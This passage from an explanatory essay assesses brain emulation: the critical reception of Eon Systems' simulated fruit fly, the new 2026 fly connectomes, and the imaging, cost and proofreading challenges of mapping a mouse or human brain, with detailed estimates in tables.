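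Eon conceded most of the technical points in its post of 10 March, two days after Andregg's thread. It acknowledged the hand-chosen mappings, the small number of behaviours and the simplified neurons. It wrote that the results do not yet prove that structure alone can recover everything a fly does, and called the fly a platform for research and demonstration. The post came too late to change what most people had heard, and it left out the 91 per cent figure.

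Andregg conceded less. He told The Verge that he stood by his claim, and that he and his collaborators think the fly is "conscious in a limited sense". He compared it to a minimum viable product, the simplest version a start-up can release, and said Eon had never called it a perfect replica. His defence depends on treating uploading as a matter of degree. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* answers this well by arguing that if using a real connectome makes something a partial upload, then the 2024 model was one before Eon worked on it, and so are many other models in neuroscience.

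### New maps that include the nerve cord

In 2026, researchers published two maps that contain much of what Eon's fly lacked. In June, teams led from Harvard Medical School and Princeton released the connectome of a female fly's brain and nerve cord, according to AZoLifeSciences' *New Open Access Connectome Unveils Intricate Fruit Fly Neural Connections* (2026). The connectome of a male fly's central nervous system followed on 3 September. It covers 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome* notes that the brain, the optic lobes (which process vision) and the nerve cord all come from one animal, with the neck between brain and cord intact.

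With the cord, modellers can follow a signal from a sense organ through the brain and down to the neurons that drive the legs. Eon's map ended at the neck, so it had to guess the rest. The cord also does a lot by itself. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* found that motor neurons in the female fly are influenced mainly by sensory neurons in the same part of the body, and that longer circuits link these local loops. Eon's fly had no such loops. Neither map includes muscles, though, so modellers still have to decide how far a leg should move when its motor neurons fire. Andregg wrote that Eon plans to scan the body as well as the brain, for much the same reason.

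Hobbyists took up the male map within days. Tom's Hardware reported on projects that used it to play Doom and Super Mario 64, and others used it to play the rhythm game Beat Saber. Mineault looked for the source code of these demonstrations and found that most did not include a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly had been trained on one song, could not play others and made little use of what it saw. Other projects put a flexible trained program on top of the connectome, or trained the connectome itself, and in those cases he thinks the connectome is "beside the point". *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026), an academic example, raises the same difficulty because it trains a controller built around the fly's wiring to move a body, so some of the controller's skill comes from training.

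Mineault wrote in September that getting a full loop to work in an intact connectome was still a research problem. A month later, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) came close in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*. They used the female map, kept every setting from the 2024 model and trained nothing. They placed the network in the NeuroMechFly body with two fixed rules. One rule turned smells and approaching objects into sensory firing, and the other turned the firing of leg motor neurons into steps. Twenty simulated flies then searched nine walled arenas for 32 sources of odour.

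| Version of the fly | Share of odour sources reached |
|---|---|
| Real wiring | 95% |
| Rewired, with each neuron keeping its number of connections | 18% |
| Mushroom body (a centre for learning about smells) disabled | 11% |
| Random walk at the same speed | 7% |
| Same leg commands replayed with the senses off | 2% |

This is the kind of control that Eon's demonstration needed. The body was the same each time and could step on its own, yet the fly rarely found the food without the real wiring and working senses. So a connectome can contribute a lot to behaviour, at least when the task is hard enough that a faulty brain fails.

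In *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison*, Park (2026) evolved simulated foragers over 600 generations, some with a compressed fly connectome and some with randomised wiring. The connectome had no detectable advantage on the main measure and did slightly worse in a final test. Randomising had created shortcuts that sent over 10 per cent of the smell neurons' output straight to the neurons that command movement, compared with 0.012 per cent in the real fly. Park's foragers could also adapt over many generations, which would help bad wiring catch up, so the result does not contradict Minnick and colleagues. But it means that whether a connectome does "better than random" depends heavily on how researchers randomise the wiring.

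Minnick and colleagues also tested 15 pathways with known roles, and only seven fully met the criteria they had set in advance. One failure is directly relevant to Eon's feeding example. Simulated sugar on the proboscis activated MN9, but simulated sugar on the leg did not, because the leg's sugar neurons supply only 0.02 per cent of MN9's input. Real flies do extend the proboscis when their legs taste sugar. Eon avoided this problem by having contact on the leg activate taste neurons in its brain model.

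Steering had a similar problem. DNa02, one of the neurons Eon uses to turn its fly, raised the activity of the leg neurons on its own side, which turns the simulated body the wrong way. Eon's fly turned correctly because Eon had set the turning direction by hand. A bigger map is still an improvement, but using it reveals errors that don't show up with a hand-made connection.

### What carries over to a mouse

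Wissner-Gross argued in his March post that if a fly's brain can control a body in simulation, a mouse differs only in scale. A reader commenting on *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* went further, arguing that crude neuron models might work better in a mouse than in a fly because each neuron matters less in a larger network. Another reader replied that this is true of random errors, which tend to cancel out, but not of an error that affects the whole network in the same way. A tiny dose of LSD, for example, changes the behaviour of an entire human brain.

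Minnick and colleagues' results support the second reader's view. In their unadjusted model, any odour activated 68 per cent of the neurons that encode smells in the mushroom body, compared with 5 to 10 per cent in a real fly. Most of the excess came from one class of neuron, and to fix it they had to cut the strength of that class's synapses to 15 per cent. They could then add a simple learning rule and teach the simulated fly to avoid a particular odour. They knew what to correct because other researchers had measured the normal response in living flies.

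For a mouse, Eon could reuse:

- the loop that alternates between brain and body, with new connections at both ends
- the neuron model, which can run on any map that gives the number of synapses and says which neurons excite and which inhibit
- the methods for checking the model, which include scrambling the wiring and predicting what will happen when researchers switch a type of neuron on or off

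It would have to replace:

- the connectome
- the transmitter predictions, which came from software developed for images of fly synapses
- the strength of a synapse, which Shiu and colleagues set using a fly's response to sugar
- the short list of command neurons, which Eon could draw up only because fly researchers had spent decades working out what individual neurons do
- the body and its ready-made controllers for walking and grooming
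- the fixed synapses, because flies have very similar wiring from one animal to the next, while much of what a mammal's cortex does depends on learning, as Mineault points out

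## Preserving and imaging a mammalian brain

Eon has no map of a mouse brain to reuse, so its staff must preserve a brain, cut it, stain it and photograph all of it in enough detail to trace the thinnest axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's signals to other cells. The best-known maps of mammalian brain tissue at this level of detail cover about one cubic millimetre, roughly a five-hundredth of a mouse brain.

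Eon uses expansion microscopy instead of electron microscopy, which was used to map the fly connectome. In theory, expansion could let a well-funded team image a mouse brain in days, but that estimate depends on combining techniques that nobody appears to have used together. At the speed Eon has given in drafts of its home page, imaging a mouse brain would take about 40 years.

### Preparing the tissue

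A brain starts to break down within minutes of losing its blood supply, so researchers usually pump preservative through the animal's blood vessels. Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues (2025), in *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue*, did this with anaesthetised mice. They flushed out the blood with salt solution for two minutes, then pumped preservative through the heart for six. The preservative contained a form of formaldehyde, which links neighbouring proteins and holds the parts of each cell in place. They then left the brain in the same solution for another 8 to 12 hours.

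For electron microscopy, technicians next soak the tissue in heavy metals, which show up under an electron beam, and set it in hard resin. A diamond knife cuts the block into slices about 40 nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). The microscope images each slice, and software combines the images into a three-dimensional one.

For expansion microscopy, Tavakoli and colleagues prepared the tissue in these steps:

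1. They cut the brain into slices 0.05 millimetres thick and attached chemical anchors to the proteins.
2. They soaked the slices in a solution that set into a gel throughout the tissue and gripped the anchors.
3. They heated the slices in detergent at 95°C for 100 minutes, so that the tissue no longer held itself together and could stretch with the gel.
4. They put the gel in water, where it swelled to about four times its original width. At this size they could add antibodies, which stick to particular proteins and mark them with a coloured dye.
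5. They added a gel that kept the sample from shrinking, then another that swelled it further, to about 16 times its original width.
6. They stained all the proteins with a general dye, which made the outlines of the cells visible.

A 16-fold increase in width increases volume about 4,100-fold. At that scale, a mouse brain would become two litres of gel and a human brain about five cubic metres.

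Either method can fail at any step:

| Step | What it must preserve | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing | Cell membranes and synapses, in their original positions | Damaged cells, or lost gaps between neighbours |
| Cutting | The path of each axon from one slice to the next | Lost slices, folds, cracks and tears |
| Expanding | The relative positions of everything in the tissue | Distortion over long distances, or a torn gel |
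| Staining | Equal contrast at the centre and the surface | Pale patches where cell boundaries disappear |
| Imaging | Enough detail to separate the thinnest axons | Axons that seem to stop or to merge with a neighbour |

### The largest pieces so far

*Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, April 2025) is the best record of how this goes in practice. It describes how the MICrONS project mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. Cutting the tissue took 12 days. The machine was automatic, but people watched it in shifts around the clock so they could stop it if it was about to lose several slices in a row. Five electron microscopes then took about six months to image 26,652 of the 27,972 slices. The images filled two petabytes, or two million gigabytes.

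Even so, the team had to change the knife and trim the block again partway through, which split the data into two parts. They built the map from a stretch of about 20,000 slices, of which they had lost only around 0.1 per cent and never two in a row. Large folds in the slices were the main cause of tracing errors. Software could line up the tissue on either side of a fold but could not recover the tissue inside it. Imaging defects were also common near the top and bottom of the cortex, where the traced fibres often contain errors.

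A whole mouse brain would need about 14 million slices of the same size. Losing 0.1 per cent would mean 14,000 missing slices, which might be tolerable if scattered but disastrous if consecutive. A single break in an axon can also disconnect many synapses. The longest excitatory axon that Bae and colleagues traced is 18.9 millimetres long and makes 2,483 synapses. A break near the cell body would have cut off nearly all of them from their neuron.

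As of 2025, the MICrONS dataset was the largest connectome dataset by number of cells and of connections, according to the project's own page, MICrONS Explorer's *cortical mm3*. Another team had published a similar volume of human cortex in 2024. Imaging that volume took 326 days with a single microscope, according to *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (Collins, Huffman and Koene, 2025).

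In 2024, Wang and colleagues imaged far more tissue than MICrONS did, but in less detail. They scanned a mouse's olfactory bulb, which handles smell, using twofold expansion. Based on dimensions reported by Collins and colleagues, the scan covered about 32 cubic millimetres of original tissue. The images were too coarse to reconstruct some of the dendrites (the branches that receive a neuron's signals) and synapses. Google is working on a mouse map that includes part of the hippocampus, a structure important for memory. In *Mouse brain research is helping us better understand human minds*, Google says it expects this to be the largest piece yet.

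Many MICrONS researchers have joined an effort to map an entire mouse brain. The New York Times (2025) reported that this would take decades or centuries with the methods available at the time.

### Resolution and molecules

Electron microscopes still produce sharper images. Bae and colleagues' images had a resolution of about 4 nanometres within each slice. An ordinary light microscope can at best separate details 200 to 300 nanometres apart, and does much worse in depth. Tavakoli and colleagues improved this to about 20 nanometres sideways and 50 in depth by expanding the tissue. The remaining difference may not matter much, because Bae and colleagues reduced the resolution of their images to 8 nanometres before tracing, to keep the data manageable.

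Tavakoli and colleagues also tested whether people could trace axons in their images. Two people traced 37 stretches of axon without seeing a fluorescent label that marked the right path. Between them they took one wrong turn in 0.88 millimetres. In another test, an expert connected 93 per cent of dendritic spines, the tiny bumps where most excitatory synapses sit, to the branch they grew from. These are good results for a light microscope, though the sample of axons is small. At the same error rate, someone tracing an axon of 18.9 millimetres would take about 20 wrong turns.

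Expansion has a clear advantage over electron microscopy, which shows the shape of a synapse but not which proteins it contains. Tavakoli and colleagues used antibodies to mark one protein found at excitatory synapses and another at inhibitory ones. On a stretch of dendrite 0.16 millimetres long, they counted 501 excitatory synapses and 80 inhibitory ones. An emulation needs this information, and for the fly model that Eon used, software had to guess it from the images.

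They could also mark electrical connections between cells, which maps made with electron microscopes usually leave out. The ones they showed link astrocytes, which are support cells, so this does not yet give modellers the electrical connections between neurons. They also marked only a few proteins at a time and used machine learning to predict where some of the others would be.

### Speed and cost

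Collins and colleagues published the main comparison of speed and cost in February 2025. They used the speeds of existing microscopes to calculate how long each type would take to image a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres and a human brain of 1.2 million, and estimated what $100 million worth of each microscope could do.

| Method | Price of one microscope | Mouse brain, one microscope | Mouse brain, $100 million of microscopes | Human brain, $100 million of microscopes |
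|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscope of the type used for MICrONS | $250,000 | 1,500 years | 3.75 years | 9,000 years |
| Multibeam electron microscope, used for the human cortex sample | $4 million | 438 years | 17.5 years | 42,000 years |
| Beam-deflection electron microscope | $500,000 | 140 years | 8 months | 1,667 years |
| Light-sheet microscope with 24-fold expansion | $104,000 | 155 years | 2 months | 388 years |
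| Lattice light-sheet microscope with 4.5-fold expansion | $300,000 | 4.7 years | 5 days | 34 years |

Collins and colleagues list "much higher speed" as an advantage of expansion, but their own figures support this for only one design, the light-sheet microscope, which illuminates one thin plane of tissue at a time and is very quick. Expanding tissue 24-fold in each dimension increases its volume almost 14,000 times, so a single light-sheet microscope would take slightly longer than the best electron microscope. Light-sheet microscopes would be faster only for the same money, because each costs about a fifth as much. Tavakoli and colleagues' microscope is slower than either, at more than nine months per cubic millimetre.

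The five-day estimate is based on the scan of the olfactory bulb, but depends on a lattice light-sheet microscope, which is sharper and so needs less expansion. For the scan, Wang and colleagues set the tissue in a gel that ultraviolet light breaks down. They imaged the top layer, dissolved it and moved on to the layer beneath, finishing in ten days. Collins and colleagues assume that 4.5-fold expansion would reveal the missing dendrites and synapses, and that imaging would take longer only because of the extra volume. That is optimistic, because going from twofold to 4.5-fold expansion spreads the dye through 11 times the volume, and a dimmer sample may need longer exposures.

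The electron microscope estimates are also optimistic. The eight-month estimate for beam-deflection microscopes, which steer the beam across several neighbouring areas before moving the sample, seems to be based on continuous operation. Their builders expect them to run 65 per cent of the time, and at that rate 200 of them would need about a year.

All the estimates assume that the tissue arrives well stained and undamaged, and the $100 million pays only for microscopes. E11 Bio (2024), which is developing an alternative to electron microscopy, estimates from a Wellcome Trust report that imaging a mouse brain with electron microscopes would cost $300 million over five years. Huffman, who wrote the comparison with two co-authors, works at E11 Bio, so the organisation has an interest in the outcome.

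Collins and colleagues consider electron microscopy the most reliable way to image a mouse brain in the near term, but think either it or expansion microscopy could produce a mouse connectome within about a decade. For a human brain, they suggest that expansion might work in 25 to 50 years, though they call this highly uncertain. They expect electron microscopy to take far longer.

### Why Eon chose expansion

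Eon does not appear to have explained its choice publicly, but cost was probably part of the reason. One multibeam electron microscope costs more than the company's $3.5 million seed round. The same money would buy 11 lattice light-sheet microscopes or 33 cheaper light-sheet ones.

Eon also seems to want the molecular information. In a July 2025 job advertisement, *Neural Tissue Processing Scientist*, Eon Systems sought someone to test antibodies, make brighter ones and amplify their signal. Expansion also suits the expertise of Ons M'Saad, whom Eon lists as an adviser. The 24-fold expansion in Collins and colleagues' comparison is her method.

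The choice also makes staining harder, because Eon wants to stain tissue a millimetre thick, about 20 times as thick as Tavakoli and colleagues' usual slices. Stains and antibodies diffuse inwards from the surface, and this takes roughly nine times as long when the depth triples. When Tavakoli and colleagues tried slices 0.3 millimetres thick, they used ten times the concentration of anchoring chemicals and heated the tissue for four hours. The images looked just as good, but the team ran its most extensive tracing tests on thinner slices.

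Eon could avoid the problem by cutting thinner slices, but it would then have to match up more cut surfaces, and an axon can be lost at any of them. A brain one centimetre long yields ten slices if each is one millimetre thick, and 200 at the thickness Tavakoli and colleagues usually use.

### Newer ways to cut less

In their comparison, Collins and colleagues wrote that nobody had a proper way to section tissue for expansion, either before or after it swelled. Three months later, Tavakoli and colleagues published a partial solution. They imaged a layer of swollen gel, sliced off most of that layer, and imaged the next one down. Each cut ran through gel they had already imaged, so the images overlapped and the team could follow axons across the joins. Twelve rounds covered a depth of only a fifth of a millimetre in the original tissue, so somebody still has to show that the method works for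 a whole brain.

A mouse brain can also be expanded in one piece. *Whole Mouse Brain Delipidation, Immunolabeling, and Expansion Microscopy* (Javeri, Ouellette and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol that removes the fats from the brain, labels it with antibodies and then expands it. Their group at the Allen Institute images such tissue with a microscope called ExA-SPIM. According to Collins and colleagues, it can image 50 cubic centimetres of expanded tissue a day, but too coarsely to map synapses, even with 24-fold expansion. The protocol therefore helps with handling a whole brain but does not produce a connectome.

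X-rays can pass through thick samples, so they might eventually make much of the cutting unnecessary. *A First Step for Expansion X-Ray Microscopy* (2026) describes what may be the first X-ray images of cells in expanded tissue. A gold stain made the cell bodies visible, but it stuck to so much else that the axons and dendrites did not show up. The aim is to move from a laboratory machine to a synchrotron, a very large and powerful X-ray source that would be far faster, but the staining would have to change before that could work.

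Davi Bock, whose laboratory took the 21 million images used to build the fruit fly connectome, now wants to bring fast electron microscopy to more areas of biology, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026).

### Imaging a mouse brain in two years

To image a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres in two years, a team has to cover about 21 cubic millimetres a month. The amount of data depends on the size of the voxels, the smallest cubes of tissue that an image records separately. Eon's drafts give a voxel width of 16 nanometres. At that width, 62,500 voxels fit along one millimetre, and a cubic millimetre contains about 244 trillion. At one byte per voxel, each cubic millimetre produces about 0.24 petabytes of data.

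The table scales this up, using the hard disk price of $11 per terabyte that Collins and colleagues give for 2023. An exabyte is 1,000 petabytes.

| | One cubic millimetre | Mouse brain | Human brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 1 mm³ | 500 mm³ | 1.2 million mm³ |
| Raw images at 16-nanometre voxels | 0.24 petabytes | 120 petabytes | 290 exabytes |
| Hard disks for one copy | $2,700 | $1.3 million | $3.2 billion |
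| Speed needed to finish in two years | – | 21 mm³ a month | 50,000 mm³ a month |
| Time at one cubic millimetre a month | 1 month | About 40 years | 100,000 years |

Other storage estimates differ mainly because of voxel size. Collins and colleagues use voxels 18 nanometres wide and get 86 petabytes for a mouse and 206 exabytes for a human. Google's estimate for a mouse is only 20 to 30 petabytes, which would mean voxels of 26 to 29 nanometres or some compression. Collins and colleagues cite software that shrinks electron microscope images up to 128-fold without making them much harder to trace. Storing images of a mouse brain is therefore affordable now, while a human brain would need heavy compression or much cheaper storage.

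The speed of one cubic millimetre a month comes from two undated drafts of Eon's home page, including the one with prices for human uploads. It does not seem to appear on Eon's actual website, and nobody outside the company appears to have confirmed it. In one draft, Eon says it has scanned 1.35 cubic millimetres of mouse brain, and in the other 1.81, which is less than half of one per cent of a mouse brain.

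The speed, about 93 million voxels a second, is believable. Five or six of Tavakoli and colleagues' microscopes could match it if they ran without stopping, and Eon describes using an array of microscopes. The 16-nanometre voxels are also just within the 18 nanometres that Collins and colleagues consider small enough for tracing. But tracing also depends on good staining and intact tissue, and the drafts include no images or error rates to judge either by.

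Eon's claims about its share of all scanned tissue are harder to accept. It describes its scans as 35 per cent of all the neural tissue ever imaged in one draft and 47 per cent of all scanned tissue in the other. Both percentages imply a world total of about 3.85 cubic millimetres, which must exclude coarser scans, since the olfactory bulb scan alone covered about 32 cubic millimetres. The total should also have grown between the drafts as Eon scanned more, which would make the later share about 42 per cent.

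Eon also claims to have built a microscope at a hundredth of the cost of existing ones, but does not say which ones. The claim is plausible if Eon means multibeam electron microscopes, since a hundredth of the price of one is $40,000, but not if it means light-sheet microscopes, for which the figure would be little more than $1,000.

According to both drafts, scanning is getting faster. Starting from one cubic millimetre a month, Eon would need to double its speed slightly more often than every four months to finish a mouse brain in two years. By the end, it would be scanning more than 90 cubic millimetres a month. To meet its own target for the mouse, it would have to average about 55 cubic millimetres a month for the earlier deadline or 33 for the later one. Even at those rates, it would have no time left for tracing, modelling or testing.

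More microscopes could provide that speed. If Collins and colleagues are right about lattice light-sheet microscopy, three such microscopes, costing less than $1 million in total, could image a mouse brain in two years. Eon would then need to prepare tissue fast enough to keep up with them and store the data. The storage array it describes in one of the drafts holds three petabytes, enough for about 12 cubic millimetres of tissue at Eon's voxel size.

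Even by the most optimistic estimates, imaging a human brain would require a factory full of microscopes. At the speed Collins and colleagues estimate for lattice light-sheet microscopes, imaging the brain in one year would take about 11,000 of them, at a cost of $3.4 billion. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* gives a similar estimate of 16,000 microscopes.

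## Tracing the wiring and correcting the errors

To work out which neurons connect to which, software has to follow every fibre through the brain images, and people then correct its mistakes by hand. For the fly brain, these corrections took about 33 person-years (one person working full-time for a year). For a mouse brain, estimates made before the latest software reach 100,000 person-years or more.

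Better software may have cut that to between 1,200 and 3,600 person-years, which is still far more labour than Eon could pay for with the money it is known to have raised. The software's developers also measured the improvement on electron microscope images, not on images of the expanded tissue that Eon uses.

### From images to a wiring diagram

Tracing starts with segmentation, which divides the images into separate cells. Google's flood-filling networks start at a single pixel and find all the other pixels that belong to the same object (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *A connectomics milestone*). This step leaves most neurons in many fragments.

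PATHFINDER, the newer Google system, then chooses which fragments to join by scoring whether each combined shape looks like a real neuron. Its developers trained it on axons that people had already checked and on impossible shapes they made by sticking two unrelated axons together.

Separate software finds the synapses. In the fly brain, it recorded each synapse as a pair of points, one on the neuron that sends the signal and one on the neuron that receives it. Looking up which neuron each point lies on gives the connectome, essentially a long table of how many synapses each neuron makes onto each other neuron. The software also records some synapses that don't exist. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) therefore excludes connections of fewer than five synapses from its analysis of the fly map.

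### Splits and merges

A split error breaks one neuron into two pieces. A merge error joins pieces of two different neurons. Splits remove correct connections from the map and merges add false ones, according to MICrONS Explorer's *Proofreading and Data Quality*.

One mistake on a long axon can affect thousands of connections. The 18.9-millimetre axon from the MICrONS map has 2,483 synapses, or about 131 per millimetre. Suppose for simplicity that it has no branches and its synapses are evenly spaced. A split two millimetres from the cell body would leave the neuron with about 260 of those synapses. The other 2,220 would be on an orphan, a fragment with no cell body, and nobody could tell which neuron they came from.

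If the software instead merged this axon with a similar one next to it, the map would show a single neuron with nearly 5,000 synapses, half of them wrong. A proofreader might notice the error because the neuron would have two cell bodies. If the second axon was an orphan, the merged neuron would have only one, and the error would be harder to spot. Real axons branch, so an error near the tip of a branch does much less damage.

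Developers can reduce merges by having the software accept only the most plausible joins, but this leaves more splits. Rieger, Lueckmann and colleagues (2026) found in *MoGen* that PATHFINDER's best setting left a combined 0.76 merges and splits per millimetre of mouse axon. At that rate, the 18.9-millimetre axon would have about 14 errors.

### How much work the fly took

More than 76 laboratories and 287 researchers, along with public volunteers, contributed to the 33 person-years of proofreading, according to UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain*. At 2,000 working hours a year, this is about 28 minutes per neuron. The male fly map of 2026 took 29 expert proofreaders three years, according to *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, or about 32 minutes per neuron.

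This work still left many synapses out. When Dorkenwald and colleagues had 826 neurons proofread again, the original versions scored 99.2 per cent for accuracy by volume. But most of the receiving ends of synapses are on fine twigs that take up little volume, and proofreaders often left these twigs unattached. They connected 94 per cent of the sending ends to a neuron, but only 45 per cent of the receiving ends. The finished connectome therefore contains 54.5 million of the roughly 130 million synapses the software detected.

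Scaling the fly's 33 person-years of proofreading by neuron count gives 16,500 person-years for a mouse, which has 500 times as many neurons, and 20 million for a human, who has 620,000 times as many. Both figures are too low, because a mammal's neurons are much larger and have more branches to check. Schons estimates that proofreading takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron. At 40 hours each, 70 million mouse neurons would take 1.4 million person-years.

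Proofreading is slow in practice. By September 2024, proofreaders on the MICrONS project had made more than a million edits to the reconstruction of one cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, Bae and colleagues report, but MICrONS Explorer describes some of the cells as "virtually untouched".

### Estimates for a mouse connectome

Most estimates start from the Wellcome Trust's 2023 report. Later estimates are far lower, mainly because they assume people will do much less of the proofreading.

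| Estimate | Time | Cost | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellcome report, 2023, as described by Schons | Up to 17 years | $200–300 million for imaging, $7–21 billion for proofreading | 20 electron microscopes running for five years, with people correcting the software's errors |
| E11 Bio, 2024 | Five years | About a hundredth of the earlier cost | Protein barcodes, expansion microscopy and cheaper segmentation |
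| Schons, 2026 | About five years | $100 million | Expansion microscopy, protein barcodes and PATHFINDER |

Sources differ on the Wellcome report's proofreading estimate. Wellcome's summary page, *Scaling up connectomics*, gives about 100,000 person-years and recommends a 10 to 15-year goal for the whole project. Rieger and colleagues use 300,000 person-years and call this the report's lower estimate. At $70,000 per person-year, 100,000 person-years would cost $7 billion and 300,000 would cost $21 billion. These match the two ends of the report's cost range, so 300,000 may be the upper estimate.

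*A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024), which sets out E11 Bio's plan, puts proofreading at more than 95 per cent of the total cost. But it estimates $300 million for imaging, $800 million for aligning and segmenting the images, and $7–21 billion for proofreading, which makes proofreading 86 to 95 per cent of the total. Either way, cheaper microscopes alone could not bring the cost down to $100 million.

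PATHFINDER accounts for much of the fall. Its developers estimate that it lets people proofread up to 84 times as fast, which would reduce the Wellcome estimates to between 1,200 and 3,600 person-years. Schons gives its speed as 67,200 cubic microns of tissue per hour. If this is the speed of a person correcting the software's output, a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres would take about 3,700 person-years, close to the higher figure.

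At $70,000 per person-year, that labour would cost between $83 million and $260 million, so PATHFINDER alone probably doesn't get the whole project down to $100 million. Barcodes or better AI would have to remove most of the remaining work. Schons's later estimate in the same essay seems safer. It puts the first mouse connectome in the "low hundreds of millions", even assuming that proofreading is basically automated.

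His estimate is also not independent of E11 Bio's. He relies partly on its barcodes, and a hundredfold cut in the Wellcome costs comes to roughly the same amount. Michał Januszewski, the lead author of the PATHFINDER paper, sounds more cautious than either. In April, he and Rieger wrote in *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping* (2026) that reconstructing entire mammal brains "remains far out of reach".

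For Eon, even 1,200 person-years would mean 600 people proofreading full-time for two years. Its $3.5 million seed round would pay for about 50 person-years.

### Giving each neuron a barcode

In ordinary electron microscope images, neighbouring axons are much the same shade of grey. E11 Bio's method, called PRISM, makes them easier to tell apart. Researchers genetically modify the neurons of a living mouse so that each one makes a random combination of added proteins. After the mouse dies, they expand the tissue and use antibodies to see which of these proteins each neuron contains.

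Eighteen proteins, each either present or absent, give 2¹⁸, or 262,144, possible barcodes. If an axon seems to stop at a damaged spot and another with the same barcode starts just beyond it, they are probably the same axon, so the software can repair the split. If the barcode changes partway along an axon, the software has probably merged two axons.

A mouse has about 270 times as many neurons as there are barcodes, so many neurons would share a barcode. The software mostly needs to distinguish neurons that touch or pass close to each other, so matches between distant neurons matter less. If all barcodes were equally common, only one in 262,144 pairs of neighbours would match by chance.

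Reading the barcodes correctly is probably the harder problem. Every combination of the 18 proteins is a valid barcode, so missing a single protein turns one neuron's barcode into another's. The thinnest axons, where tracing errors are most likely, also have the least room for the proteins. Staining for so many proteins takes several rounds, which adds to the imaging time.

When Payne described the method in December 2024, E11 Bio had tried it on part of a mouse's hippocampus. It planned to increase both the number of barcodes and the volume of tissue about tenfold each year, and to map a whole mouse brain by the end of 2029. Payne still expected people to handle some difficult cases.

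Barcodes would suit Eon's mouse work, since they need the same expansion and antibody staining that Eon already uses. They would be much harder to use for human uploads. Only living neurons can make the barcode proteins, so doctors would need to deliver new genes throughout a living person's brain, and could not add barcodes to a brain that had already been preserved.

Light microscopes can also support tracing without barcodes, but Tavakoli and colleagues tested this on less than a millimetre of axon. Eon would need to measure error rates over much longer distances before it could estimate its proofreading costs.

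### AI proofreading

Several recent tools automate part of the checking, but their results are hard to compare because each measures something different.

*MoGen* improves PATHFINDER by generating artificial pieces of neuron for it to learn from. When Rieger and colleagues replaced 10 per cent of the impossible shapes in its training data with generated ones, errors fell from 0.79 to 0.76 per millimetre, or by 4.4 per cent. They estimate that this would save 157 person-years on a mouse brain. That estimate assumes a baseline of 300,000 person-years; with Wellcome's baseline of 100,000, the saving would be about 52. When they replaced 50 per cent, the part of the software that judges shapes did slightly worse than with real data alone.

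*Autoproof* (2025) reattaches orphan fragments. In a test on a million unexamined fragments of a fly connectome, it reattached 200,000 accurately enough to skip human review. This replaced about four person-years of work but raised the share of connections captured by only 1.3 percentage points. Many small fragments carry few synapses, so attaching them takes a lot of work for little gain. *Probe-EM* (2026) keeps a person in charge and reduced proofreading time by a third on one dataset.

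*ConnectomeBench2* (Brown, Farkas and colleagues, 2026) reported a stronger result in June. The team collected more than 716,000 decisions by expert proofreaders, from fly, zebrafish, mouse and human tissue, and trained a single model that matched human accuracy at correcting splits and identifying merges. Once a merge is identified, someone still has to cut the two neurons apart in the right place.

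There is also much less evidence for human tissue. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Synapse and Neuron Proofreading in Connectomics* (2026) reports that the test set in the dataset's second release has 22,094 merge corrections from mouse tissue but only 60 from human tissue. Brown and colleagues also found that they could predict where the model would do worse on unfamiliar data. A company working with a new kind of image could use such predictions to have people check those areas first.

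Zetta AI, which aligns images, traces neurons and proofreads the results for research groups, grew out of the mouse cortex project, according to Princeton University (2025). It has reportedly removed 51 per cent of merge errors automatically. The figure seems to come from a talk by Dodam Ih about mapping the mouse connectome, but the Foresight Institute's speaker page, *Dodam Ih*, lists the recording under April 2026 without giving any results. Without a published test, it is unclear what tissue the figure applies to or how many correct branches the software cut by mistake. Even if the figure is right, nearly half the merge errors and all the split errors would remain.

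### Errors per millimetre, from fly to human

Applying PATHFINDER's rate of 0.76 errors per millimetre to all three species shows how accurate the software would have to become.

The fly brain contains about 149 metres of wiring. Rieger and colleagues estimate that a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex contains "several kilometers" of it, which the table takes as four, and that a whole mouse brain contains 500 times as much. The lower figure for a human brain follows Januszewski and Rieger, who describe the human brain as a thousand times larger than a mouse's. The higher figure uses the ratio of the two brains' volumes, which is about 2,400. The last row assumes that a person takes one minute to find and fix each error.

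| | Fly brain | Mouse brain | Human brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of wiring | 149 metres | 2,000 km | 2–4.8 million km |
| Errors | 113,000 | 1.5 billion | 1.5–3.6 trillion |
| Errors per neuron | About 1 | About 22 | 18–42 |
| Proofreading | 1 person-year | 12,700 person-years | 13–30 million person-years |

A mouse brain has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly brain, but tracing it would produce about 13,000 times as many errors. Correcting the mouse's errors would also take several times the 1,200 to 3,600 person-years suggested by PATHFINDER's speed. To finish in 3,600 person-years, each person would have to fix an error every 17 seconds.

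If each error takes a minute to correct, people could correct a mouse brain's wiring in 100 person-years only if the software made no more than one error in every 167 millimetres, about 127 times fewer than it makes now. To correct a human brain's wiring in the same time, even on the lower estimate, the software could make only one error in every 167 metres, which is longer than all the wiring in a fly's brain.

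These numbers are rough. The error rate comes from axons in one sample of mouse cortex, and other parts of the brain may be easier or harder to trace. The fly figure is probably too low, because fly neurons are much finer than mouse neurons. Human tissue may also have a different density of wiring or preserve less well. But these uncertainties are unlikely to eliminate a difference of a thousandfold or more between mouse and human.

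### Which errors an emulation could tolerate

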